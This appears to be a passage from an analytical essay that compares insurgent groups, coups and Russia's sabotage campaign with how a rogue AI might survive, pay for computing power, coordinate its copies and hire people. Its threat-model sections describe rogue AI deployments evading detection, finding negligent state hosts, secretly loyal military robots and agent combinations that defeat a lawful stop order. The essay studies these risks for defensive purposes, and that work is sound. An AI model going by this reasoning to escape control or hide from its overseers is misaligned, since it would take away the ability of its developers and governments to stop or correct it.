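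A refuge inside the country may be just as valuable as one abroad. Al-Qaida in Iraq had some shelter in Syria, but it also relied on refuges in the deserts and farmland of Anbar province. In late 2006 and early 2007, tribal militias turned against the group while American troops moved into those areas, and within a year the group had lost the province. Connable and Libicki doubt that losing the Syrian refuge alone would have done nearly as much damage.

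Some groups fund themselves through a business instead of a sponsor. The FARC, a left-wing insurgency in Colombia, operated in remote areas for years without seriously threatening the government. It grew stronger after entering the drug trade in about 1981 and eventually controlled a large zone of the country. The government began to reverse this after 2000, with at least $4.9 billion in American military support. By its own count, the FARC's membership fell from 17,000 to 8,000 between 2001 and 2007.

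Phillips reviewed ten quantitative studies in *What explains the survival of terrorist groups?* (2016) and found that larger groups and those with allies tended to last longer. Size is partly a result of survival, just as it is partly a result of winning. It also brings a risk, most serious early on, because every new member is another person who might talk.

Even a group that the state has defeated may persist. Peru crushed the Shining Path in 1992, but it re-emerged about ten years later. The Lord's Resistance Army has not attacked inside Uganda since 2005, but its remnants have occasionally surfaced in neighbouring countries. Both groups survived on the scale used here, although for long periods neither posed much threat to the state it had fought.

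### Computing power for a rogue AI

A rogue AI needs computing hardware, electricity and usually a network connection, so it can't live in a forest or on donated food as some insurgents have. It needs money to pay for the hardware, power and connection unless it steals them. It also depends on the people who control the hardware to leave it running, whether or not they know what it is. Without hardware, it is a file that does nothing until someone runs it.

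In early 2026, METR thought a rogue deployment inside an AI company was plausible only if it was small and not highly robust. The survival of such a deployment would depend mostly on whether anyone noticed it and told someone who could act, as it does for a Ugandan rebel group in its first weeks.

The closest equivalents to Lewis's villagers are the people who own the machines, sell computing time and process payments. They are probably more willing to inform, since few of them would be loyal to a rogue AI or afraid of it. But they may be much less likely to notice one, because a rogue AI might look like any other paying customer to a data-centre operator, whereas armed strangers stand out in a village. OpenAI took months to discover some of the incidents involving its own agents, even though it had good reason to watch them.

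The main argument that a rogue AI would stay weak is that it would lack computing power. How much work an AI system can do depends on how many copies it can run and how fast, and both depend on hardware. The leading companies own or rent enormous data centres, while a rogue AI would have only the hardware it could rent, buy or steal without attracting attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a million advanced chips and a rogue AI has a thousand. If they run the same model, the company gets a thousand hours of AI work for every hour the rogue AI gets.

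The gap would also tend to widen. Companies use their hardware to develop better models, so a rogue AI that did not improve would soon be out of date. To keep up, it would have to improve itself as fast as the whole industry with a tiny fraction of the hardware. Efficiency gains would let it do more with each chip, but the companies would benefit from them too, probably sooner. If it acquired more hardware to catch up, it would become easier to find.

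This is a strong argument against a rogue AI outgrowing the companies, but it would be weaker if they slowed down. Governments might halt development because AI had become too dangerous, and a rogue AI would have no reason to obey. Governments that could agree on a halt might also agree to keep hardware away from rogue systems. But that could be harder to enforce than the halt, because a few companies and their data centres are much easier to watch than every advanced chip already in private hands.

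The argument also applies less to survival than to growth. Insurgents are nearly always outnumbered. When the Cuban army launched its last big offensive against Fidel Castro in 1958, it had 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers, and Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters. Castro won within months, largely because the army was demoralised and the United States had just withdrawn its support from the government. A rogue AI could remain active for a long time with a thousandth of its opponents' computing power if those opponents were slow or divided. Advanced chips are spread across many countries and owners, so it may be easier to keep such a system small than to eliminate every copy.

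### Earning money lawfully

A rogue AI that rented its hardware would need an income. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, is one of the best measures of whether an AI system could earn one by ordinary work. AI agents receive real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis, each with the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare their work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

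The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced a score of 41.3 per cent for the newer model.

An AI system that has to pay its own way could lose money on the index's projects if its success rate is low. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the total value of the 240 projects as more than $144,000, or about $600 each. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If clients paid only for acceptable work, then by a rough calculation an agent that succeeded 15.8 per cent of the time would earn about $95 per attempt,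 less than that spending limit. At 41.3 per cent it would earn about $248.

The calculation assumes that the AI does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, and that the spending limit is close to the real cost. Both assumptions could be far from true. Still, the calculation suggests that during 2026 lawful freelance work went from a probable loss to a plausible source of income.

To earn a living, however, an AI system would also have to find clients, build a reputation and collect payment. The agents in the test did not have to do any of this, and they had more than thirty professional programs ready to use. Clients would also soon tire of a freelancer whose work was unacceptable more than half the time. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to design a bathroom in 3D, but it made only a crude model and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator. An AI system also can't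 sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name, so it would probably need a person or company to stand in for it, and that person might inform on it.

A rogue AI working as a freelancer would also face competition. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public at $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Clients could buy the same work directly, which should push down what any AI freelancer can charge. An escaped system would also quickly fall behind newer models. One that was still at the best score of October 2025 would complete one project in 40, while the newest model on the market completed about two in five. A rogue AI could turn to crime, as the FARC did, but then it would have victims, and the police would have a reason to look for it.

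### A state as the AI's sponsor

A state could solve most of these problems at once by supplying hardware, money and protection from foreign police. Military writers distinguish active support, which a government gives on purpose, from passive support, where a neighbouring state can't keep insurgents out, according to Small Wars Journal. Governments don't always fit either description. Between 2003 and 2009, Syria at various times supported, allowed, overlooked and obstructed foreign fighters on their way to Iraq, and parts of its government seem to have worked against each other.

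A negligent state is probably easier for a rogue AI to find than one willing to help, because it would only have to fail to check who was using its data centres or fail to act on foreign complaints. The finding that insurgents gained little from hosts that did not want them may not apply to AI, since those insurgents were often cut off in places without supplies. A rogue AI could run only in a place with reliable power, good connections and plenty of chips, where it could buy what it needed from ordinary businesses. Its host would not need to be next door to its target, so it would have more possible hosts than most insurgents have. However, few countries have large numbers of advanced chips, and those that do have their own reasons to keep track of them.

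A hostile state could offer far more, including enough hardware to weaken the argument from computing power. It might see a rogue AI as a cheap way to hurt a rival, much as governments have used insurgents. But it would be sheltering something it did not control, perhaps inside its own networks. Sponsors of insurgents take a similar risk, but they can usually cut off weapons and money. A government that had let a rogue AI spread through its data centres might no longer be able to withdraw its support.

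A cautious government would more likely try to obtain a copy of the system and run it under its own control. If that worked, the AI would no longer be rogue, and the opponent would be a state using AI as a weapon. That state would have far greater resources than any insurgent group, but also a capital, an economy and leaders that other states could threaten.

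## Coordination, from clandestine groups to coups

A group that survives its first months still has to get its members to do what its leaders want. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which leaders have to delegate to people they cannot fully observe. Those people may want more violence than the leaders do, choose targets that damage the cause, or waste money.

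A company controls its employees with reports, audits and the threat of dismissal. A clandestine group can use the same tools, but every report is also evidence, and every meeting gives the police another chance to notice the group. Leaders who want more control must therefore accept a higher risk of exposure.

### Paperwork and exposure

Many groups accept the risk and keep a surprising amount of paperwork. Marone (2014), reviewing Shapiro's book, mentions employment contracts with holiday rules and buyout offers for less committed members. Shapiro used 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups active since 1880, along with internal records of al-Qaida in Iraq that American-led forces captured in 2007. The records show disagreements about tactics and spending, and a bureaucracy that grew over time. Shapiro developed the theory before the records became available, so they test it more fairly than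 examples picked to illustrate it would. They are still a biased sample, because groups that kept no records can't be included.

In Shapiro's account, the dilemma's severity depends on how far members' aims differ from their leaders', how selective the violence has to be, how unsure members are about which attacks would help, and how much pressure the government applies. Selectivity seems to matter a good deal, since RAND found that insurgents who used terror broadly tended to lose, while those who limited civilian deaths were more likely to win. A group that gives up control to stay hidden may therefore suffer politically.

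The risk of exposure builds up quickly as a group makes more contacts. If a group must make 100 contacts (messages, meetings or payments), each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays hidden is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With 200 contacts, the chance falls to 13 per cent.

Independence means that the exposure of one contact does not change the chance that any other is exposed. This is rarely true, because a single informer may know about dozens of meetings. At the opposite extreme, all 100 contacts depend on the same secret, which the police have a 1 per cent chance of discovering. The group then has a 99 per cent chance of staying hidden and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything at once. The average number of exposed contacts is one in both cases, but independent risks produce frequent small leaks rather than a rare disaster.

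The dilemma also seems less rigid than Shapiro's theory implies. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, reorganised itself into cells and became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro replies that the change depended on new "organizational technology" and that such innovations are rare. Marone asks what counts as organisational technology and whether it really is rare. If a better way of organising can ease the dilemma, software that takes over administrative work might too.

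### Hierarchies, networks and allies

RAND found that unified hierarchies did better at insurgency than fragmented networks, though most of the insurgencies it studied combined the two. A loose network of cells may still appeal to a weak group because it can survive the arrest of a leader whose loss would bring down a hierarchy.

This is weak evidence that hierarchy itself wins wars. Urban insurgencies tended to be more networked than rural ones, but they also faced more capable police. By Shapiro's reasoning, government pressure pushes a group to give up control, so a group that can keep a clear chain of command is probably facing a weak government. RAND warns that its findings are correlations. Still, they are discouraging for an adversary inside a capable state, because networks are the form of organisation most likely to survive there and have the worse record of winning.

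Groups can also try to make up for weakness by working together, and those with allies tend to last longer. Phillips (2014), in *Terrorist Group Cooperation and Longevity*, studied groups active between 1987 and 2005 and found that this link was strongest in more capable and less democratic states, where groups should find it hardest to operate. The number of partners mattered more than who they were. Part of the link may exist because groups that last longer have more time to find partners.

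Later research has made the picture less clear. Phillips (2018), in *Terrorist Group Survival*, reports that few variables consistently predict how long a group lasts, and that some studies find groups benefit from competing with each other. Alliances are also hard to form. Bacon (2017), in *Hurdles to International Terrorist Alliances*, uses al-Qaida's experience to explain why groups from different conflicts struggle to trust each other. They have no court to enforce promises, have little reputation for keeping their word, and cannot be sure they will need each other again.

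### How growth changes the pace of attacks

Larger groups are easier to expose, but they can do more. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) examined nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008. As groups grew and gained experience, they attacked more often, but their individual attacks did not become deadlier.

Clauset and Gleditsch compare a terrorist group to a factory. Each cell takes roughly the same time to prepare an attack, however large the group is. An attack brings publicity and recruits, the recruits form new cells, and the cells work in parallel, so the group's attacks come closer together. In their simulation of 10,000 groups, the gap between attacks was inversely proportional to the number already carried out. If the gap after the first attack was 200 days, the gap after the tenth would be 20.

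The simulation deliberately leaves out the government's response, so it describes a group that nobody stops. The real data have a similar limitation, because a group reaches its fiftieth attack only if the state fails to destroy it before then.

Clauset and Gleditsch's explanation assumes that each attack takes a lot of human work, so a group can't greatly increase its pace without more people. They write that the production of terrorist events "cannot be automated". They were less sure about cyberattacks, which they expected would still need labour, but perhaps much less. AI agents that can plan and write software weaken the assumption more for cyberattacks than for physical attacks, which still need people on the spot. Where the assumption fails, an adversary could attack faster by adding computing power instead of recruits.

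### Coups

Coups are the main exception to the rule that small groups lose to capable states. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count only overt attempts to remove the chief executive, and treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that standard, 227 of 457 attempts (49.7 per cent) succeeded.

| Region | Coup attempts, 1950–2010 | Successful |
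|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Many of these attempts took place in weak states, but the armed forces also took power in Greece in 1967 and Chile in 1973, where working police forces and armies controlled the whole country.

Half of coup attempts succeed, compared with 4 per cent of terrorist groups, but the two rates are measured from very different starting points. A terrorist group is counted after its first attack, whereas coup plotters are counted only when they openly try to take power, by which time they think they have a good chance. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that governments foiled before anyone acted, partly because governments often invent plots to justify repression. For example, they do not count the alleged plot over which Haiti arrested eight senior police officers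 in October 2000.

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that we can learn almost nothing about governments from the success rate of coups against them, because plotters wait until their chance of success justifies the risk of punishment. In a simple version of the argument, plotters who want to win exactly as much as they fear punishment will act once their chance of success reaches one half, whether the government is strong or weak, but a strong government will face fewer attempts.

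This fits the history reasonably well. According to On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, there were roughly 12 coup attempts a year worldwide in the 1960s and at most three by 2016. Plotters did not become less successful, however. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because a result at least that good would occur about 12 per cent of the time if the true success rate were still one half. For a threat model, the number of attempts is therefore more informative than the success rate. Europe's 12 attempts in 61 years are better evidence of how safe its governments are than the 4 successes among those attempts.

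### What officers expect of each other

Coup plotters often win even though they rarely command most of the army. Singh's *Seizing Power* offers an explanation based on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*), rather than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

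In a small example, again with invented numbers, an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at 0, and gets an extra 1 from staying loyal to the government, whoever wins. If the officer thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, joining it is worth 10*p* and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 1. Joining is better when *p* is above 0.55. An officer who mildly prefers the government will therefore still join a coup that looks slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. If every officer reasons this way, a general belief about whether the coup will succeed is self-fulfilling.

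Officers in Ghana, where Singh did most of the interviews, largely confirmed this. They said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to end up with the winner and to keep their soldiers out of a bloodbath. The reverse happened in the failed Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters had little backing. The plotters then doubted that their own troops would obey and called off their attack on parliament. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh told On the Media that the broadcast defeated it.

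The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the general theory but thinks Singh is too quick to dismiss ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and the data begin in 1950, which excludes several important European and Asian coups. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and at first seemed to be gaining support among senior commanders. Their support collapsed when the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered them suppressed. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters announced on television that they had taken over, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup.

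Orbach's cases qualify Singh's theory but don't overturn it. The emperor's order was decisive partly because every officer knew that the others would obey it, and the Turkish crowds made it hard to believe that the coup had already succeeded. *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (Aslan, 2020) also found that the theory fits Turkey well. It covers four coups that began outside the normal chain of command. The 1960 coup succeeded, and those in 1962, 1963 and 2016 failed. The harder problem is that researchers mostly learn what officers expected from interviews years later, when the officers know who won and can easily misremember having expected it.

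If Singh is broadly right, a capable state's main protection against a coup by its own officers is that each officer expects the others to refuse to join, and its tanks and intelligence services help little.

### Coups with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove that protection. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he thinks mature democracies are fairly robust against military coups but less so against executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Powell and Thyne exclude seizures of power by a sitting leader, so their success rate of one half doesn't apply to executive coups.

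Davidson expects AI to help such a leader in two ways. If the leader's faction controlled much better AI systems than its opponents, it could outmanoeuvre courts, legislators and rival parties. AI could also replace the people whose cooperation the leader now needs. Officials and soldiers have their own ethical standards, and a leader has to offer them some justification. One unpopular military government in Ghana eventually handed power back because the country could not function without the many people who opposed it. A government that could automate their work would have less reason to give way.

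Soldiers are the most extreme case. Davidson describes members of the American military as strongly opposed to breaking the law and confident that their colleagues are too, which makes it very hard for a president to enlist them in a coup. But current law might allow the government to build military robots that simply obey the president. The robots might also have a secret loyalty, meaning that someone had designed them to serve one person without others knowing. Davidson thinks that secret control of 10 per cent of an automated force could be enough for a coup if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

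The argument is strongest for a future in which machines do most of the work of governing and fighting. Armies still consist mainly of people, so the second mechanism is for now a forecast. The first mechanism requires less automation, but one faction must have a large and lasting lead in AI.

A head of state is also hardly a resource-limited adversary, so the scenario is more useful here for what it implies about a rogue AI. In Capozza's model of coups, plotters get their influence from arms, command and proximity to power, while numbers alone add nothing. Ten thousand copies of an AI system on rented hardware have none of these three, but a misaligned system that a government had already installed in its ministries and armed forces might have them all. A threat model should therefore consider the authority that governments give AI systems at least as carefully as the number of copies that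 might escape.

### When separate permissions add up

AI systems inside a government might take control away from it without any plot. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, consider AI agents that help run a country's computing infrastructure. They use "capture" to mean that civilian authorities can no longer exercise an essential power over that infrastructure, such as stopping a dangerous AI system, and have no independent way to regain that power. The authorities might still own the hardware and have the legal right to order the system stopped.

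Sahoo and Shenk analysed an imaginary system of five agents, each with its own limited permissions. From the normal starting point, no single agent could defeat a lawful order to stop an AI system, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents could. Similarly, none of four emergency powers approved by different offices was dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations were. The agents did not plan or learn, and each did only what its rules allowed.

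The result concerns one design that Sahoo and Shenk worked through by hand, without an experiment. The 10 in 31 is not a probability, and it doesn't show how often real systems have this flaw. The result does prove that a government can approve every agent separately, without a mistake about any of them, and still be unable to stop the group. Checking the agents together would reveal the problem, since adding an agent can only increase what the group can do. Sahoo and Shenk also find that a stop order is reliable only against the failures its enforcement covers, and that a stricter order interferes with legitimate restarts.

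Capture in this sense differs from loss of control to AI. A group of agents might obey one faction or company perfectly even though the lawful government has lost its power over them. An AI system could also escape from a laboratory test without weakening anyone's constitutional authority.

### Copies of one model

Copies of an AI system can work together on a scale that no clandestine group could manage. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on a single mathematics problem. Four days of work by that many agents equals about 110 years of continuous work by one agent.

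Mathematics suits this way of working because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, whoever produced it. A campaign against a state has few results that can be checked as reliably. If one agent misjudged how a government would react, the others might have no way to tell until it was too late.

Shapiro's dilemma would probably be less severe for copies of one model than for human members. With the same training and instructions, the copies should have roughly the same goals, so they would need less supervision. Their goals could still diverge as they received different tasks and information, and they would have to exchange results over networks that other people own and monitor. Using more agents also makes exposure more likely. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the operation, the chance of staying hidden would again be about 37 per cent,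 even though each agent would be 100 times safer than each contact in the earlier example.

However, the risks would probably not be independent, because copies share habits, flaws and technical traces. Investigators who learned to recognise one copy might be able to find many of the others. If the developer still had the original model, it could also run copies in a laboratory and study how they behaved, which no police force has ever been able to do with a terrorist group. An AI operation of this kind would be closer to the example of the single shared secret, where the group usually stays hidden but loses everything if it is discovered.

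How much this helps the defenders depends on who else uses the model. If millions of ordinary customers run it too, defenders could not tell which copies were rogue just by recognising the model. A rogue system might also have changed since it escaped, making the developer's copy a poorer guide.

Shared flaws would also reduce the benefit of having many agents. If three independent reviewers each miss a mistake 10 per cent of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. Three copies with the same blind spot will all miss it 10 per cent of the time, and so will 10,000 copies. A large group of agents could therefore be very fast and still fail because of one error that none of them could detect.

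The main change for people who misuse AI may be that they need fewer accomplices. If AI did enough of the planning and administration to reduce the 100 risky contacts to 10, the chance of staying hidden would rise from 37 per cent to about 90 per cent. But this estimate leaves out the company that runs the AI system, which might keep records of everything the group asked the system to do and could use them to expose the group.

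Human officers in a coup have to guess what the others will do, whereas copies of one model inside a government could predict each other fairly well. If a single model ran most of an army's machines, one flaw or secret loyalty could affect all of them at once, and a plotter would not need to persuade anyone. Using models from several developers would make that less likely. By Davidson's reasoning, though, it would not be enough if the unaffected machines stood by, so a government would also have to decide in advance what they should do when another part of the army broke the law.

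## Recruiting people to act

An insurgent leader needs fighters, and an AI system without a body would need a person for almost any physical task. Both have to choose people whose motives they can't observe, so the principal-agent problem starts before they give any orders.

### Money and belief

A rebel leader with money can usually recruit faster than one without. In *Inside Rebellion*, Weinstein (2006) argues that the money also attracts the wrong people. The book compares the National Resistance Army, which brought Museveni to power in Uganda; Renamo in Mozambique; the Shining Path in Peru; and a richer branch of the Shining Path in a coca-growing valley.

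A poor group can offer recruits only hardship and the promise of a distant reward, so most of the people who join believe in the cause. A group with drug money or a generous sponsor also attracts opportunists, who can easily claim to be believers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people might join a rebellion and only 50 of them care about its aims. Without money, the group gets those 50. If it pays 200 recruits but can't tell who believes in the cause, it gets about 10 believers and 190 opportunists, so it is four times as large but has a fifth as many members it can rely on.

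Weinstein calls the first kind of group an activist rebellion and the second an opportunistic one. Activists share norms and largely police themselves, so their leaders can direct violence at particular people. Opportunists are harder to discipline because they may leave if their leaders stop them looting, and civilians suffer more indiscriminate violence as a result. Disciplined groups could still be brutal. In Weinstein's account, Ugandan villagers who informed for the government often disappeared. Peru's truth commission blamed the highly ideological Shining Path for more than half of the deaths reported to the commission.

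The theory also fits less well where groups force people to join, as Renamo often did. Leaders sometimes appeal to both money and belief, since people who believe in the cause may still need money for food.

Belief has another advantage over material rewards as a group grows. In the model in *Rebel Motivations and Repression*, rebels have to share material rewards but not psychological ones. A prize of $1 million gives each rebel $10,000 in a group of 100 and $1,000 in a group of 1,000, but the satisfaction of taking part in history does not shrink when more people join. A principal that pays a wage for each task avoids this problem, but only while its income lasts.

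### States that delegate war

Governments that sponsor insurgents face the same problem. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) argues that a state backs rebels to avoid fighting its enemy directly, and gives up some control in return. The rebels have their own aims. They may use the sponsor's weapons against the wrong people, keep fighting when the sponsor wants peace, or draw it into a war it hoped to avoid. A sponsor can try to choose rebels who share its aims, monitor them and threaten to cut off support, but close supervision makes its involvement harder to deny.

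India's experience in Sri Lanka is an extreme example. India armed and trained Tamil militants in the early 1980s, then sent peacekeepers in 1987 who ended up fighting the Tamil Tigers. In 1991 a Tiger suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi, who had sent the peacekeepers when he was prime minister.

Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood later found, in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (2014), that rebels with foreign sponsors tended to commit more violence against civilians. This fits Weinstein's theory, since a group with outside money has less need of local goodwill. It is also a reason not to assume that a hidden principal would have complete control over its proxies, since the sponsors in these studies had embassies, spies and armies and still often failed to get what they paid for.

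### Russia's disposable agents

Russia's recent sabotage campaign in Europe delegates much smaller jobs, often to disposable agents. These are people hired for one or a few tasks, usually online, whose arrest does little harm to whoever hired them. Officials told the Financial Times that Russia turned to disposable agents after European countries expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia therefore seems to have adopted this method partly because it had lost a better option in those officers.

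The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, tracks the campaign with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) records 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, from vandalism to arson and assassination plots. Poland had 31, more than any other country, and France had 20.

The total covers incidents that authorities or the media have directly attributed to Russia, according to ICCT's *In the Media* (2026). Establishing who carried out an attack can take years. Of the 41 incidents added since the previous report, 29 were older cases, including 20 from 2024. The other twelve were from the second half of 2025 or early 2026. Investigators will probably add more from that period, so the low number may not mean that attacks have slowed. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage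 attempts in 2025. Most of these are not in the count, and some may have had nothing to do with Russia.

ICCT has identified 172 perpetrators, who have little in common apart from an interest in money.

| Characteristic | Perpetrators |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | 11 |
| Aged 18 to 21 | 14 |
| Previous criminal record | 44 (26%) |
| Clear pro-Kremlin views | 26 (15%) |
| Lived outside the country they targeted | About half |
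| No formal link to Russian intelligence | About 95% |

The categories overlap. The largest group consisted of people from former Soviet states who had settled elsewhere in Europe, often Ukrainian refugees without secure incomes. Some did not know whom they were working for. Most of the pro-Kremlin perpetrators did know, and most of them also took money, often several thousand euros. ICCT suggests they earned more because they were willing to attempt more serious attacks. Belief and pay went together in these cases, whereas in Weinstein's theory they are mostly opposed.

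These figures cover only the perpetrators whom investigators identified. Amateurs are presumably easier to find than trained officers, so the true share of professionals could be well above 5 per cent. About 90 per cent of those identified worked with at least one other person, so the popular image of a lone perpetrator is mostly wrong, though having partners may be one reason investigators caught them.

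The pay was low. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, based on an expert workshop that the British defence think tank held in Warsaw, gives a range from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for serious crimes such as murder. Participants said recruits often did not receive what they had been promised. A teenager convicted in Lithuania of setting fire to an IKEA shop got a used car instead of the promised €10,000.

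If all 172 had received $10,000, the total would be about $1.7 million over four years. Most got far less, but the estimate leaves out unidentified accomplices and the salaries of the Russian officers who planned the operations, who may have cost more than the people they hired.

### How often the hired hands failed

The first ICCT and GLOBSEC report covered 110 incidents, of which 89 went ahead and 21 (19 per cent) were foiled (Vlasenko, 2025, *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*). The researchers expected the real number of foiled plots to be significantly higher, since intelligence services do not always disclose them.

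The share of plots foiled may be much higher. European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. If both accounts are true of the same campaign, the first report must be missing at least 69 foiled plots. The services may also be counting plots that nobody has firmly attributed to Russia, and they have an interest in looking effective. Anything from a fifth to somewhat more than half seems possible.

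The difference matters most for a plan with several steps. If each of five hired tasks has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all five succeed about 33 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, all five succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Russia's campaign mostly avoids this problem because its attacks do not depend on each other, and RUSI's workshop participants argued that even a failed attack can spread fear and use up police time. The same recruits would be much less useful to an adversary that needed five particular tasks done in order. It could retry a failed step, but that would increase its risk of exposure.

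Moscow also seems to have found that disposable agents have limits. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) reported in May 2026 that Russia was moving from one-time recruits to more professional networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* describes Russia relying more on organised crime in 2024 and 2025, preferring people with military or police experience, and doing more training inside Russia. Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in those two years, as many as it opened from 1991 to 2023.

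ABW's assessment can be consistent with ICCT's 95 per cent, because that figure covers four years and many countries, and members of a criminal network may have no formal link to Russian intelligence. If professional cells are better at staying hidden, they will take longer to appear in the data. The assessment can't show whether Russia changed its methods because amateurs had done badly or because it wanted to attempt more serious attacks. Either reason would suggest that cheap recruits were not enough for what Russia now wanted.

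### What the campaign achieved politically

RUSI describes Russia's aims as making support for Ukraine more burdensome, testing how NATO countries respond and weakening public trust in their security services. The campaign did impose burdens. Air cargo companies changed their security procedures after parcels caught fire in 2024, and Poland deployed thousands of soldiers to guard infrastructure after an attack on a railway in November 2025. On the scale used here, Russia has caused harm and briefly disrupted services.

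Concessions are much harder to find. Poland responded by closing all three Russian consulates in the country, Notes from Poland reported. EU leaders agreed in December 2025 to lend Ukraine €90 billion. Poland, France, Germany and Britain account for more than half of the incidents, and none of the four has stopped supporting Ukraine.

Governments might have given even more without the sabotage, and a change in public opinion could take longer to affect policy. Polish attitudes to Ukrainian refugees have hardened since 2022, an effect Russia is thought to want. But the cost of supporting refugees, disputes over grain imports and domestic politics could each explain that on its own. No one has measured a political effect that the campaign clearly caused.

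The campaign is also run by a state. Russia's intelligence officers can plan for years from territory where European police can't arrest them. Russia also has personal connections that a new adversary would lack. Some Ukrainian refugees were contacted by people they had known before the war, and one German recruit was still in touch with a former militia commander. Several criminals disappeared from Russian wanted lists and later turned up in Europe as saboteurs, so Moscow may have been able to offer them removal from the lists, which would be more valuable to them than money.

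Russia's campaign shows that strangers will commit crimes for small sums from a client they have never met. But the campaign had a state behind it, which an AI system with a payment account would not, and we can't tell from this case how much it would have achieved without that support.

### AI agents that hire people

There is now a little direct evidence of AI systems as employers. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents offer paid tasks to people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 offers publicly visible on 20 February. Software posted 99 of them by connecting directly to the site.

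Use of a programmatic channel does not prove that an AI acted by itself, because a person can write the software or approve each offer. Mehta and Deshkumar found that about 42 per cent of the programmatic offers came less than a minute after the previous one, compared with 17 per cent of those posted through the ordinary website. This suggests automation, but a simple script could post as quickly without any AI. An AI agent could also operate a web browser and look like a person. The number of AI employers could therefore be higher or lower than 99.

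Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious offers into six categories, mostly kinds of fraud, information gathering and social media manipulation. None is violence or sabotage. The categories contain 35 offers, about 12 per cent of the total, although a later test in the same paper found 51 abusive offers, or 17 per cent. Earlier research they cite found abuse in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people. The definitions of abuse differ, but there is no sign that AI employers are unusually malicious.

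Some of the 35 offers also look fairly innocent. Of the 12 classed as reconnaissance, 7 asked workers to phone a public library, apparently to confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar also counted a request to bring someone a cold soft drink at a particular door in Barcelona as security-relevant. They are cautious because a worker sees only the immediate task and can't tell what larger purpose it serves. That is a fair point about what the website makes possible, but a category this broad is a poor measure of actual abuse.

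Few of the jobs seem to have been done. The 303 offers had places for 12,049 workers, because a single offer can have hundreds of places. A table in the paper gives the share of places filled as 0.8 per cent. The text mentions 295 offers that were at least partly filled, but the surrounding figures make sense only if 295 is the number of places filled, which would be 2.4 per cent of the total. Of the 37 offers marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded.

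The offers attracted at least 30,000 applications, and the site had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. By July it said it had more than 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. The problem was with the employers. One of the researchers applied for a small task, did it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also reports earning nothing.

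This evidence comes from a new website's first two weeks, when many people were probably trying it as a joke. The tasks were still small in July, such as checking that a shop existed or watering a tree. The low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that AI agents can't get people to work for them. There were many applicants, so an agent that wrote sensible offers and paid promptly would probably do much better.

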